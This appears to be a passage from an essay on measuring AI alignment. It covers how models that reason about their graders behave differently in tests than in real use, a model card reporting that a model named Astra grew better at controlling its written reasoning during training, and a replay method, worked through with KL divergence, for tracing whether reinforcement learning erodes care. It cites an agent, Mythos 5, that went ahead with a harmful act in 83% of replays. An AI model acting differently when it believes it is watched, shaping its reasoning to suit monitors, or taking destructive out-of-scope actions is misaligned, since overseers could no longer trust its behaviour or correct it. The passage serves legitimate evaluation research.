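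Tests can also understate how often models respect warnings. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that reason a lot about how they will be graded respected them more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the ranking of Sol and Astra is probably more reliable than either model's rate.

### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

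Comparing two finished models mixes all these influences. Comparing the pretrained model with later stages of the same training run, up to the final agent, would isolate the effect of reinforcement learning much better. OpenAI tracks misalignment flags across reinforcement learning steps to investigate how training contributes to bad behaviour. Tracking destructive or out-of-scope acts over the same steps, starting with the pretrained model, would give direct evidence on whether human-like care survives.

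The Astra card reports two trends within a run, though neither concerns side effects. Astra became better at controlling its written reasoning during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. It also wrote slightly more about grading and monitoring in its reasoning, by an amount that varied between datasets. This second trend shows that reinforcement learning can change what a model attends to, though a model that reasons more about its graders is not necessarily less careful with other people's files.

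Replays are a practical way to make the missing comparison. A developer could take the moment just before a harmful act and sample the next step many times from the pretrained model, from saved versions along the run, and from the final agent. Suppose the final agent goes ahead in 83% of replays, as Mythos 5 did. If the pretrained model goes ahead in 1%, the final agent's KL divergence from it at that decision is at least 3.4 nats, and training has overridden a careful prior. If the pretrained model goes ahead in half of them, the divergence is at least 0.24 nats, and a penalty toward that model would have left most of the danger in place.

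The transcript would bias the result, because the final agent wrote everything up to the decision and a pretrained model tends to continue text in a similar way. Starting the replay from the original instructions avoids this problem, but a pretrained model would rarely get far enough into a hard task to face the decision.
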